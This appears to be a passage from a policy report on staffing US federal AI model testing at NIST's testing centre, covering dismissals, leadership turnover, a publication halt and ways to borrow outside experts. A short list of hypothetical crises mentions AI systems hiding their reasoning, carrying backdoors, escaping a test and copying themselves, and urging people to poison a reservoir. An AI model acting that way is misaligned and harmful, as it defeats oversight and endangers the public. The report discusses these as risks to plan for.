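Axios did not define "technical staff". Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* reports that NIST had hired the 42 under provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act that allowed it to recruit scientific, engineering and professional personnel, so some of them may have had technical training. But neither article reports that any of the institute's model testers were dismissed.

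The institute survived under a new name, which the administration gave it in June 2025, and by December it was advertising for an AI research scientist. It is unclear why NIST dismissed so many fewer people than expected. Howard Lutnick, who became commerce secretary in February 2025, may have helped limit the dismissals. At his confirmation hearing he had praised NIST's scientists and called the agency "an essential hub of knowledge", as Meyer reported.

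### Voluntary departures from the institute

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025 after a year in the post. She had overseen the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She later joined Anthropic. Elham Tabassi, who had been the institute's chief technology officer, moved to the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

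A large salary could explain Kelly's move but probably not Tabassi's. Kelly had worked in the Biden White House, so she might have left after the election regardless of pay. Resignations among engineers and researchers would be better evidence than the departures of two senior officials, but NIST has not published a count of them.

NIST also lost many of its managers. Its director left at the start of 2025, and a June presentation by NIST (2025) lists acting officials in at least seven posts, including director, chief financial officer and chief counsel. Acting managers may be slow to approve an unusual salary or to promise a recruit a long-term job.

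The Department of Commerce's *DOC Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (September 2025) acknowledged that the department would benefit from more AI experts to support its own use of AI. The department's main talent programme was basic AI training for every employee, which may help an economist use a chatbot well but cannot replace someone who knows how to test a frontier model.

### Court rulings and reinstatements

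In late February 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that OPM had no authority to order other agencies to dismiss employees. NIST went ahead with its dismissals a few days later. One dismissed employee told Government Executive, as quoted by Route Fifty, that NIST apparently did not think the ruling applied to it.

On 13 March the California judge ordered six departments to reinstate probationary staff, but Commerce was not one of them. The same day, a Maryland judge issued a broader order covering 18 agencies, including Commerce, because the agencies had not given states the advance notice required for mass layoffs. Commerce, which had dismissed nearly 800 probationary employees, put many of them back on the payroll, often on paid leave.

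In April the Supreme Court suspended the California order, an appeals court suspended the Maryland one, and Commerce dismissed its reinstated employees again. That September the California judge ruled that OPM had acted unlawfully. He ordered agencies to correct records that wrongly blamed the employees' performance, but he did not order agencies to give them their jobs back. The appeals court threw out the Maryland case because the states lacked standing.

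It is unclear how many of the 73 NIST employees returned, even briefly. The lawsuits helped clear people's names but gave them little practical job security. A researcher with another offer would not wait seven months for a judgment that did not restore the job.

### What happened to the 2024 recruits

One former official estimated that only a tenth of about 250 surge recruits were still in government by April 2025. Some recruits had fellowships that were due to end anyway. But heavy losses are believable, given what happened at several of the teams that recruited technologists.

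In February 2025 the new leadership of the U.S. DOGE Service, formerly the U.S. Digital Service, dismissed about 40 staff. Later that month another 21 resigned together, about a third of those absorbed into DOGE's work. They wrote that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems or put sensitive data at risk. Musk called them Democratic holdovers who would have been fired if they had not resigned. Neither account attributes the resignations to pay.

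The General Services Administration, which manages property and technology for other agencies, closed its 18F software team on 1 March 2025. About 90 people lost their jobs. 18F built and repaired digital services for agencies that paid for its help, and officials called it non-critical. Nine months later, OPM launched the Tech Force to recruit engineers for much the same work.

Some of the 2024 recruits did stay. The U.S. Digital Corps fellows who graduated in July 2026 had presumably joined in 2024. They were early in their careers and had a path to permanent jobs, so they had more to gain from staying than a senior engineer who could easily return to industry.

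It is unclear how many of the 39 recruits to the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps remain. The first had joined only in June 2024, so almost all of them could still have been on probation when the dismissals began.

### CISA's lost third

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, lost nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of its workforce, through dismissals and resignations. They included David Stern, the driving force behind a programme to warn organisations about ransomware attacks. According to The Record's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, industry leaders and state and local officials told a senator that the agency had become less responsive.

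CISA had already tried paying staff to stay. In 2025, the inspector general for its parent department found that the agency had spent $138 million on retention bonuses over five years, managed the programme badly and paid some people who did not qualify. The bonuses may still have kept some specialists from leaving, but they could not protect anyone from dismissal or make the agency's future look secure.

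DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency* that by June 2026 CISA was preparing to expand hiring again. The homeland security secretary said the department had a plan to rebuild the agency over the next year. Yet the administration's 2027 budget proposed eliminating nearly 900 more of its positions and cutting more than $700 million. A careful applicant would want to know whether the agency was going to grow or shrink.

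Although most of the people who left CISA were not frontier AI experts, an AI regulator would need cybersecurity investigators too. CISA's experience suggests that replacing them takes much longer than dismissing them. About 250 of its recruits were still waiting for security clearances in September 2026.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the testing centre, by then called CAISI. He held the job for four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that he lost it after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

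The Commerce Department did not give that reason. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction while he was still completing his entry paperwork. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply-chain risk. Mitchell also cited a report that the National Security Agency was nevertheless using Anthropic's Mythos model.

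The administration could reasonably have cited a conflict of interest, since a director with financial ties to Anthropic might have had to stay out of decisions about one of the few companies the centre tests. But officials could have checked this before they appointed him, and he might have been able to sell any shares. If the Post's account is right, the removal sets a bad precedent for recruitment, because people who know frontier models well have usually worked for one of a handful of companies, any of which could fall out with a future president.

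Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave Rozen, a Reuters reporter, no reason. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to announce a new director in the coming weeks (Axios' *Scoop*, July 2026). But in its April statement to Mitchell, the department called Fall "the next Director" and did not describe the job as temporary.

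Nearly four months after the resignation, the centre still had no permanent leader. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only at the end of June, was also the centre's acting director. The vacancy came at a bad time, because the White House had recently made the centre more important in deciding which models had crossed a dangerous threshold (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*).

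Other senior AI officials left. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, departed in March without a named replacement, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In October Trump gave the job of coordinating AI policy to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Frequent changes at the top make it harder for testers at CAISSI, as the centre is now called, to know whether a project will survive, even if they may not care much who holds that post.

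### The halt to publication

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model tests while they carried out Trump's new order on frontier AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials were increasingly worried that advanced models could be used to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing and to share its results within the government.

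A detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, so there is a sensible case for keeping some results secret. But politicians in both parties thought the halt went too far. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). He pointed out that the centre's public tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

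In July, despite the halt, the centre and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee that deals with China, cited that assessment in an August letter to Lutnick. He complained that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's AI plan had asked for such evaluations. He wanted the department to justify the halt and the removal of both directors.

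Researchers also value being able to publish because it lets other experts check their work and helps them find their next job. Britain's institute offers the freedom to publish as one way to make up for lower pay. An American tester who accepted a federal salary partly for the same freedom had good reason to feel misled in June 2026, although it is not known whether anyone resigned over it.

### Closer to the White House, and not hiring

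The plan to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House became public in October 2026, after months of development. According to Reuters, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. If the centre has two or three dozen staff, as its budget suggests, losing three senior people would leave a noticeable gap.

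By November, officials had also asked staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. They spoke to the Associated Press (AP) anonymously to avoid repercussions for current staff, which suggests that some people close to the centre thought speaking openly was risky. The AP also reported, in the same story carried by ABC News, that the centre has "experienced departures", but gave no number.

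The centre was not replacing them through open recruitment. NIST had listed no openings on the careers page in September, and the page was unchanged on 19 November. One small route remained open through a National Academies programme, which supplies research associates to the Applied Systems team and has application rounds in February and August.

NIST does not explain the halt. Money is a plausible reason, since the centre's annual allocation had not grown and a two-year loan had run out. The centre also had no permanent director, and may have been waiting for one to choose new staff. Lack of work is an unlikely reason, because NIST says on the same page that the 17 tasks in Trump's AI plan are as important as ever.

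### The administration's reasons

Trump had promised voters a smaller government, and probationary employees were the quickest group to cut. OPM also argued that probation is the last stage of hiring and that nobody has earned a permanent job until it ends. Government auditors had found years earlier that managers often failed to use probation to remove poor performers.

That supports careful decisions about individuals, but not dismissing people because they are new. The California judge found that agencies had blamed performance without properly assessing it. Agencies that had to rehire people also lost some of the savings. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce official under Biden, told Axios that even an administration that wanted a different policy would do best to keep its non-partisan technical staff.

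The administration wanted a different AI policy. When Lutnick renamed the institute in 2025, he said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. An elected government is entitled to change an agency's priorities. Even Frazier, who opposed the cuts at NIST, wrote that the institute's reduced capacity was less surprising, because Biden had created it to pursue his own approach to AI risk.

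In June 2026 Trump moved about 8,000 federal employees in jobs that influence policy into a new category that makes them much easier to dismiss. The administration says this will increase accountability and let agencies deal quickly with poor performers, according to AIP's *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026). It is unclear whether the category covers anyone at CAISSI, but senior staff who wrote rules for an AI regulator would be obvious candidates, and they could then have little protection even after passing probation.

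### Pay, politics and budgets

OPM's public data cannot show why frontier AI staff leave. OPM records departures by occupation but has no category for people who test AI models, who may count as IT specialists or computer scientists. Its government-wide figures are also hard to interpret. OPM's director said in late 2025 that about 317,000 employees would leave that year and about 68,000 would join. Most departures counted as voluntary, but about 154,000 people had accepted an offer to resign and stay on the payroll for several months, often while their agencies were planning layoffs. Many of them might have stayed if their jobs had been safe.

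The timing of the departures is better evidence. People who joined in 2024 knew that companies paid more and accepted federal salaries anyway. The risk of dismissal rose suddenly in February 2025, while the pay gap did not. The largest documented losses, at the Digital Service and 18F, resulted directly from the new administration's decisions. Pay probably explains steady resignations that would have continued under any president, and these could be numerous at a centre whose staff can double their salaries by leaving.

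Pay matters more when an agency tries to rehire people who have left. Axios noted in March 2025 that technical staff who lost federal jobs could easily find private work and might not want to return. An agency that dismisses a good engineer by mistake may have to outbid a company to get her back, which federal pay rules rarely allow.

Politics seems to have done the most harm among the centre's leaders, and budgets best explain why it is not recruiting. Both problems would remain if Congress raised the pay cap. A larger budget alone would not give the centre a secure role either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the centre's responsibilities are not written into law, so officials can reassign them at any time.

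Job insecurity has not stopped people from applying for federal technology jobs. CISA and the Tech Force both found hundreds of recruits after the cuts. *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that by June 2026 OPM was promoting shared job notices and technology recruiting programmes, methods the Biden administration had also used. But most of these recruits were probably not choosing between the government and a frontier company, and someone giving up $1 million in shares has more reason to ask whether the job will exist in a year.

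High turnover also means an agency needs more posts to do the same work. Suppose a regulator has 120 technical posts, needs six months to train each new tester, and takes seven months to fill each vacancy, as agencies do for jobs that require a Top Secret clearance.

| Average stay | Empty posts | People still learning | Fully trained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 44 | 38 | 38 |
| Two years | 27 | 23 | 70 |
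| Four years | 15 | 13 | 92 |

With the same number of posts, an agency whose staff stay for four years has almost a third more trained testers than one whose staff stay for two. Faster hiring would also help. If the agency filled vacancies in 100 days and staff stayed for two years on average, only about 14 posts would be empty. It could reduce the gaps further by recruiting replacements before fixed terms ended, but only if it could afford to pay two people during the handover.

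## Borrowing experts instead of employing them

Outside experts could do much of the testing in an urgent case if an agency had hired and cleared them in advance. But only officials may make the final decision, and an agency needs its own experts to judge a contractor's work. Experts who help the government while keeping their company jobs give up little pay, but they have much worse conflicts of interest than recruits who resign from those jobs.

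### Ways to borrow an expert

The federal testing centre, CAISI, already seeks outside help. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered not only federal jobs but also guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits.

| Arrangement | Who pays | How long | What the person may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment | The lending organisation, the agency or both | Two years, extendable to four | Lead projects, but not supervise federal staff |
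| Guest researcher | Usually the home institution | Set by agreement | Do research with agency staff |
| Privately funded fellowship | A foundation, company or scientific society | Usually one or two years | Depends on how the agency takes the fellow on |
| Expert or consultant appointment | The agency, or the outside employer if the person works unpaid | Up to two years full-time, or indefinitely if only called when needed | Advise and lead projects, but not make final policy decisions |
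| Special government employee | The agency, the outside employer or both | Up to 130 days a year | Depends on the job, because this is an ethics status |
| Contractor | The agency, through a company | Length of the contract | Advise, test and build |
| Federally funded research centre | Mainly the sponsoring agency | Long-term | Research and advise |
| Private evaluator | Donors, developers or the government | Often a single test | Test models if the developer agrees |

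An IPA assignment suits a university researcher. The university can keep paying the salary, and a foundation can reimburse it, so the agency may pay nothing. But the Institute for Law & AI reports that these assignments usually take three to six months to arrange, and for-profit companies cannot take part. The Institute for Progress considers them a stopgap that could not staff even a limited version of the testing centre.

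Agencies can appoint company employees as experts or consultants, but the rules forbid using these appointments to do the work of regular employees or to "fill in during staff shortages". The testing centre therefore could not simply give its unfilled jobs to consultants.

Special government employees follow looser ethics rules than regular staff. Their outside employers can keep paying them, so an OpenAI engineer on loan might avoid both the pay cut and the loss of unvested shares. But the criminal conflict-of-interest law still applies, and it treats an outside employer's financial interests as the employee's own. The engineer could not test an OpenAI model, and perhaps not a rival's either, since a bad result for Anthropic could benefit OpenAI. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the engineer would have few models left to test.

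These personal conflict rules mostly don't apply to contractors' staff, although the agency must check whether the contracting company itself has a conflict. Contractors are therefore easier to bring in, but the agency has less protection against a tester with a financial stake in the result.

Federally funded research centres are private organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements. RAND and MITRE run several of them. The centres' staff often have security clearances and know how agencies work, so the Institute for Law & AI considers them the easiest outside experts to mobilise.

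Private evaluators include METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems pose serious risks. METR has historically relied on donations and refused payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. A developer therefore could not threaten to stop paying METR, but it could refuse METR access to its next model.

### The plan for a reserve of AI experts

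The Institute for Law & AI's surge plan, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy originally published, starts with seven crises that could happen within two to five years:

- A public model works out secret details of US satellite coverage from unclassified sources.
- A military warning system raises false alarms and hides its reasoning.
- A foreign government triggers a backdoor in an AI system that protects the power grid.
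- An American cyber-espionage agent escapes during a test and copies itself across networks.
- Hackers steal and publish a model that is good at biological design.
- Someone bypasses a model's safeguards and uses it to create a new pathogen.
- A drug company's AI agent designs a toxic chemical and tries to get people to put it in a reservoir.

The plan then matches each crisis to some of its eight types of expertise. All seven crises need people who can evaluate and attack models, which is also the main skill a regulator needs. The stolen-model case also needs specialists in defending AI systems but no other type, while the power-grid case needs six types in all. The plan doesn't match application security to any crisis, even though that group includes people who defend against jailbreaks and one of the crises begins with a jailbreak, so its lists are a rough guide to whom the government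 should recruit.

The institute interviewed officials and outside specialists and searched public information to find out where these experts work. Companies have the most, followed by a mix of universities, research centres, non-profits and independent researchers. The institute found small groups inside government at the NSA, the Pentagon's research agencies, the national laboratories and CAISI. CAISI had slightly more than 20 staff, which is close to what one would expect from the centre's $10 million budget.

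The institute would turn this scattered group into a National AI Reserve Corps:

1. **List existing staff.** Agencies would report their AI security experts, with their skills and clearances, to OPM.
2. **Choose a home.** A permanent office in the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST would run the reserve.
3. **Recruit.** The office would look for the skills agencies lacked, and hire people who would keep their usual jobs.
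4. **Clear them.** Vetting would start as soon as the office had chosen someone, long before any crisis.
5. **Train them.** Reservists and agencies would practise together, perhaps twice a year, possibly alongside AI conferences.
6. **Call them up.** In a crisis, the office would send reservists to the agencies that asked for them, for up to 130 days a year.

Reservists would have job protection like that of military reservists. The government could pay them at General Schedule rates, and their employers could add to that where the law allowed. OPM could create a hiring authority for the reserve, but Congress would have to fund the reserve and could offer higher pay.

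Clearing reservists before they are needed is cheap. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 100 people would cost more than $500,000. Keeping them ready would be harder, because they would change jobs, develop new conflicts of interest and need regular training.

The choice of agency also matters. Several frontier company researchers told the institute they would be less likely to join a programme run by the Department of Homeland Security, because of its bureaucracy and some of its work. NIST understands the technology better but has little experience of emergencies.

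A crisis could also make employers less willing to release their experts. A university can end an IPA assignment at any time, and an AI company whose own model had escaped would want to keep its best security staff. The reserve would therefore need several people with each skill, from different employers.

### A part-time Tech Force

Mahmood proposes a Tech Force Reserve for more routine work. Its members would also be special government employees who kept their private careers, but they would help the Pentagon use AI rather than stand by for a crisis. He suggests that Congress authorise $100 million for a pilot, to cover pay and security clearances. The defence secretary could start a smaller pilot under existing law.

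The 130-day limit is about half a working year. Paying each reservist the top General Schedule salary for that time would cost about $98,600, so $100 million would pay for roughly 1,000 people before clearances and overheads. That is far more people than a testing agency needs. A reserve of 40 evaluators working half the year would cost about $4 million and do the work of 20 full-time staff.

Mahmood published the idea as a think-tank proposal in March 2026. Three months later, OPM and the Pentagon opened the War Force, which recruited engineers for full two-year terms instead.

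He also wants to extend a Pentagon exchange programme, which brings in company employees for fixed terms, to AI jobs across government. This would fill the gap left by the IPA, but it would do little for a regulator unless the staff came from companies the regulator did not oversee.

### A national AI laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department. The laboratory would study how to measure AI systems, test models for security risks and advise on export controls. Its staff would not be civil servants, so it could hire more freely and pay more than NIST. The federation also expects that the freedom to publish would attract industry researchers who are tired of working on company secrets.

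A prototype of the proposed laboratory, with dozens of researchers and support staff, would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. As a guide to the size of the full laboratory, the federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-sponsored centre with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

That comparison understates the cost of frontier expertise. The Software Engineering Institute spends about $186,000 a year per employee, including overheads, which is less than the top General Schedule salary alone. At the $456,000 per person that the Institute for Progress assumes, $130 million would pay for about 285 people. A laboratory that competed with AI companies on pay would employ even fewer on that budget.

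Recent research centres took about 18 months to open after they were first announced, so a laboratory announced in December 2026 would probably open in mid-2028. The federation's plan is still a think-tank proposal, and Commerce would have to show that no existing centre could do the work.

Commerce would also have to show that it had enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. The federation therefore also wants to expand the existing testing centre, partly so that the centre can oversee the laboratory. This plan would move many of the jobs outside the civil service, but the government would still need a core of permanent experts.

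### A foundation for NIST

The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act would create a non-profit foundation to support NIST. *The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) compares it with the foundations that already support federal health, farming and energy agencies. According to PolicySoup's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act*, the foundation would have an appointed board of 11 and could accept private gifts, pay for fellowships and transfer money to NIST.

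The House Science Committee approved an earlier version of the EPIC Act in June 2024, less than a week after its introduction, according to AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act*. Members of both parties reintroduced the bill in both chambers in April 2025, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to foster public-private partnerships for NIST reintroduced in House, Senate*. In mid-2026, PolicySoup still listed the Senate version as in committee. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

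The foundation could help NIST pay for a few fellows, but the Federation of American Scientists doubts it could provide enough lasting technical capacity. A testing centre also cannot plan around gifts that may stop, and the donors most interested in AI testing include the companies whose models the centre tests.

### How earlier schemes performed

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress as fellows since 1973, and later began placing them in federal agencies too. It has reported that 40 to 50 per cent of its fellows stay in policy work afterwards. That is a good result for a temporary programme, but the figure includes jobs outside government, and most fellows were not AI specialists. Applicants may also have already wanted a policy career.

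Reserves have a weaker record. The National Disaster Medical System calls up doctors and nurses who keep their ordinary jobs between deployments, much as an AI reserve would do with its experts. It has sent teams to many disasters, but GAO found in 2020 that it had far fewer responders than its target. In 2008 the State Department planned a reserve of 2,000 outside experts to help stabilise countries after wars, but Congress never funded that part of the programme and the reserve was never formed.

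Both examples suggest that an AI reserve would need steady funding even in years when nothing went wrong. An AI regulator could reduce this problem by using its reservists for routine model tests, which would also keep them in practice.

Research centres have done better. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has built and landed several Mars rovers, and the Energy Department relies on such centres for much of its science. But they depend heavily on their sponsors. The Federation of American Scientists describes complaints that the Energy Department micromanaged its laboratories after tightening oversight, and that some centres drifted beyond their original missions. A sponsor that knows little about AI could also micromanage its centre or let it drift.

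### Decisions that only officials may make

Federal contracting rules reserve "inherently governmental" work for officials. This covers decisions that require discretion or value judgments on the government's behalf. A contractor may test a model, report that its safeguards failed and recommend a delay, but an official must decide whether the remaining risk justifies keeping the model off the market.

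White House guidance tells agencies to keep enough experienced employees to evaluate contractors' work and come up with alternatives, so an official cannot just sign a contractor's report. The guidance also calls for close supervision when one contractor assesses another. This affects the plans to authorise private testers, since an agency could hire another private firm to check them but would have to supervise that firm closely.

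### Losing knowledge when people leave

Borrowed experts take their knowledge with them when they leave. After four continuous years, an IPA assignee must return to the lending organization for at least a year, and one of the fastest emergency appointments lasts no more than 60 days in any 12 months. A regulator that relied on such people would repeatedly have to explain its past decisions to newcomers.

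Some turnover is useful in a field that changes this fast. A researcher who arrives from a good laboratory may know about an attack that permanent staff have never seen. The agency can keep part of that knowledge by having the researcher turn the attack into a reusable test and work alongside a permanent employee. The ability to tell when a particular company's answers are incomplete is harder to pass on, because it usually comes from dealing with that company over several years.

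### Working for the companies again

A borrowed expert may go easy on a former or future employer. No good study has measured this among AI testers, but research on other regulators offers some evidence. In a 2018 study of US patent examiners, the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them.

The prospect of a private-sector job can also make officials tougher. Ed deHaan and colleagues reported in 2015 that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had, on average, pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill. An ambitious tester might similarly build a reputation by finding a flaw that others had missed. The incentive probably depends on whether future employers value toughness and can see who did the work.

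Companies could also learn from employees they lend to the government. The law permanently bars former officials from representing others before the government in a specific case they worked on, but someone who returned to OpenAI would still know how the regulator tested models and where its tests were weak.

The safest sources of borrowed experts are universities, national laboratories and non-profits with no financial stake in AI companies. Former company employees who have sold their shares are also useful, particularly if they work on other companies' models. Current employees can teach courses and explain how training works, but a regulator should keep them away from decisions about individual models.

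### The 2023 dispute over Horizon

Private donors raise a different problem, because they may have ties to AI companies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, pays for technology experts to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico reported that more than a dozen of its fellows were working on AI in Washington. Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had earlier given OpenAI $30 million, and one of its leaders was married to a founder of Anthropic.

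Critics argued that the fellowships drew lawmakers' attention toward speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also feared that proposals to license advanced AI would protect the leading companies from competitors. Horizon replied that it did not promote particular policies and that fellows worked for the offices that hosted them.

The reporting showed who paid the fellows, but not that any donor had told them what to recommend. But donors can have influence without giving orders. If a foundation mostly funds people who worry about catastrophic risks, the government will hear more from them, even if each one gives honest advice. The same would be true of a foundation that preferred people who thought the risks were exaggerated.

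Offices that accept fellows can fairly answer that they would otherwise have had no technical adviser. They also choose their fellows and can ignore their advice, but this protects an office least when it has no other expert who could tell that the advice was one-sided.

Company funding creates a more direct conflict of interest. In December 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund a group of AAAS fellows who advised Congress on AI. AAAS said the companies had no say in choosing the fellows. Even so, a regulator would find it hard to defend a ruling on an OpenAI model if OpenAI had helped pay one of the testers.

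A public agency could avoid most of these disputes by paying borrowed experts itself. If it accepted private money, it could pool gifts from many donors, publish their names and choose the experts without consulting the donors.

### A two-week test of a dangerous model

Suppose a regulator learns that an unreleased model may give beginners useful help with a biological weapon. The regulator can legally delay the release but must decide within two weeks.

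The regulator assigns five permanent employees: a senior evaluator, a software engineer, a biologist, a lawyer and a project manager. It also calls up seven outsiders, whom it has already cleared and checked for conflicts of interest. Two are biologists from a national laboratory, three are evaluators from a non-profit, and two are university researchers who specialise in bypassing safeguards.

| Days | Borrowed experts | Permanent employees |
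|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Suggest the most informative tests | Define the question, get access to the model and recheck conflicts |
| 3–4 | Adapt existing tests to the model | Set up secure computers and control who can use the model |
| 5–9 | Attack the safeguards and judge whether the answers are accurate | Direct the work and repeat the most important tests |
| 10–11 | Explain their findings and disagreements | Hear the developer's reply and weigh the evidence |
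| 12–14 | Answer remaining questions | Write the reasons and put the decision to a senior official |

If everyone worked ten weekdays, the outsiders would do 70 of the 120 days of work. At the top General Schedule rate, their pay would total about $53,000. Money would hardly matter in this case, even if the agency paid them several times as much.

Preparation would matter much more. An agency that started arranging IPA assignments on the first day would probably get its experts months after the deadline. Even an order under an existing contract normally takes several weeks, according to the Institute for Law & AI, so the contract would need terms that let the agency call in experts immediately. Emergency appointments might take only days, but a new recruit without a clearance could not compare the model's answers with classified weapons research.

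Even the best staff could not gather some kinds of evidence in two weeks. The most convincing test would measure whether beginners with the model did better at real laboratory tasks than a group without it, but such a trial usually takes longer. The experts might be able to report only that the safeguards failed and that the model's answers were accurate and hard to find elsewhere. A senior official would then have to decide whether that was enough to delay the release.

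If the developer challenged the decision in court, the case could last for months. The outsiders would be back in their usual jobs by then, so the permanent staff would need to understand the tests well enough to defend the decision without the outsiders' help.
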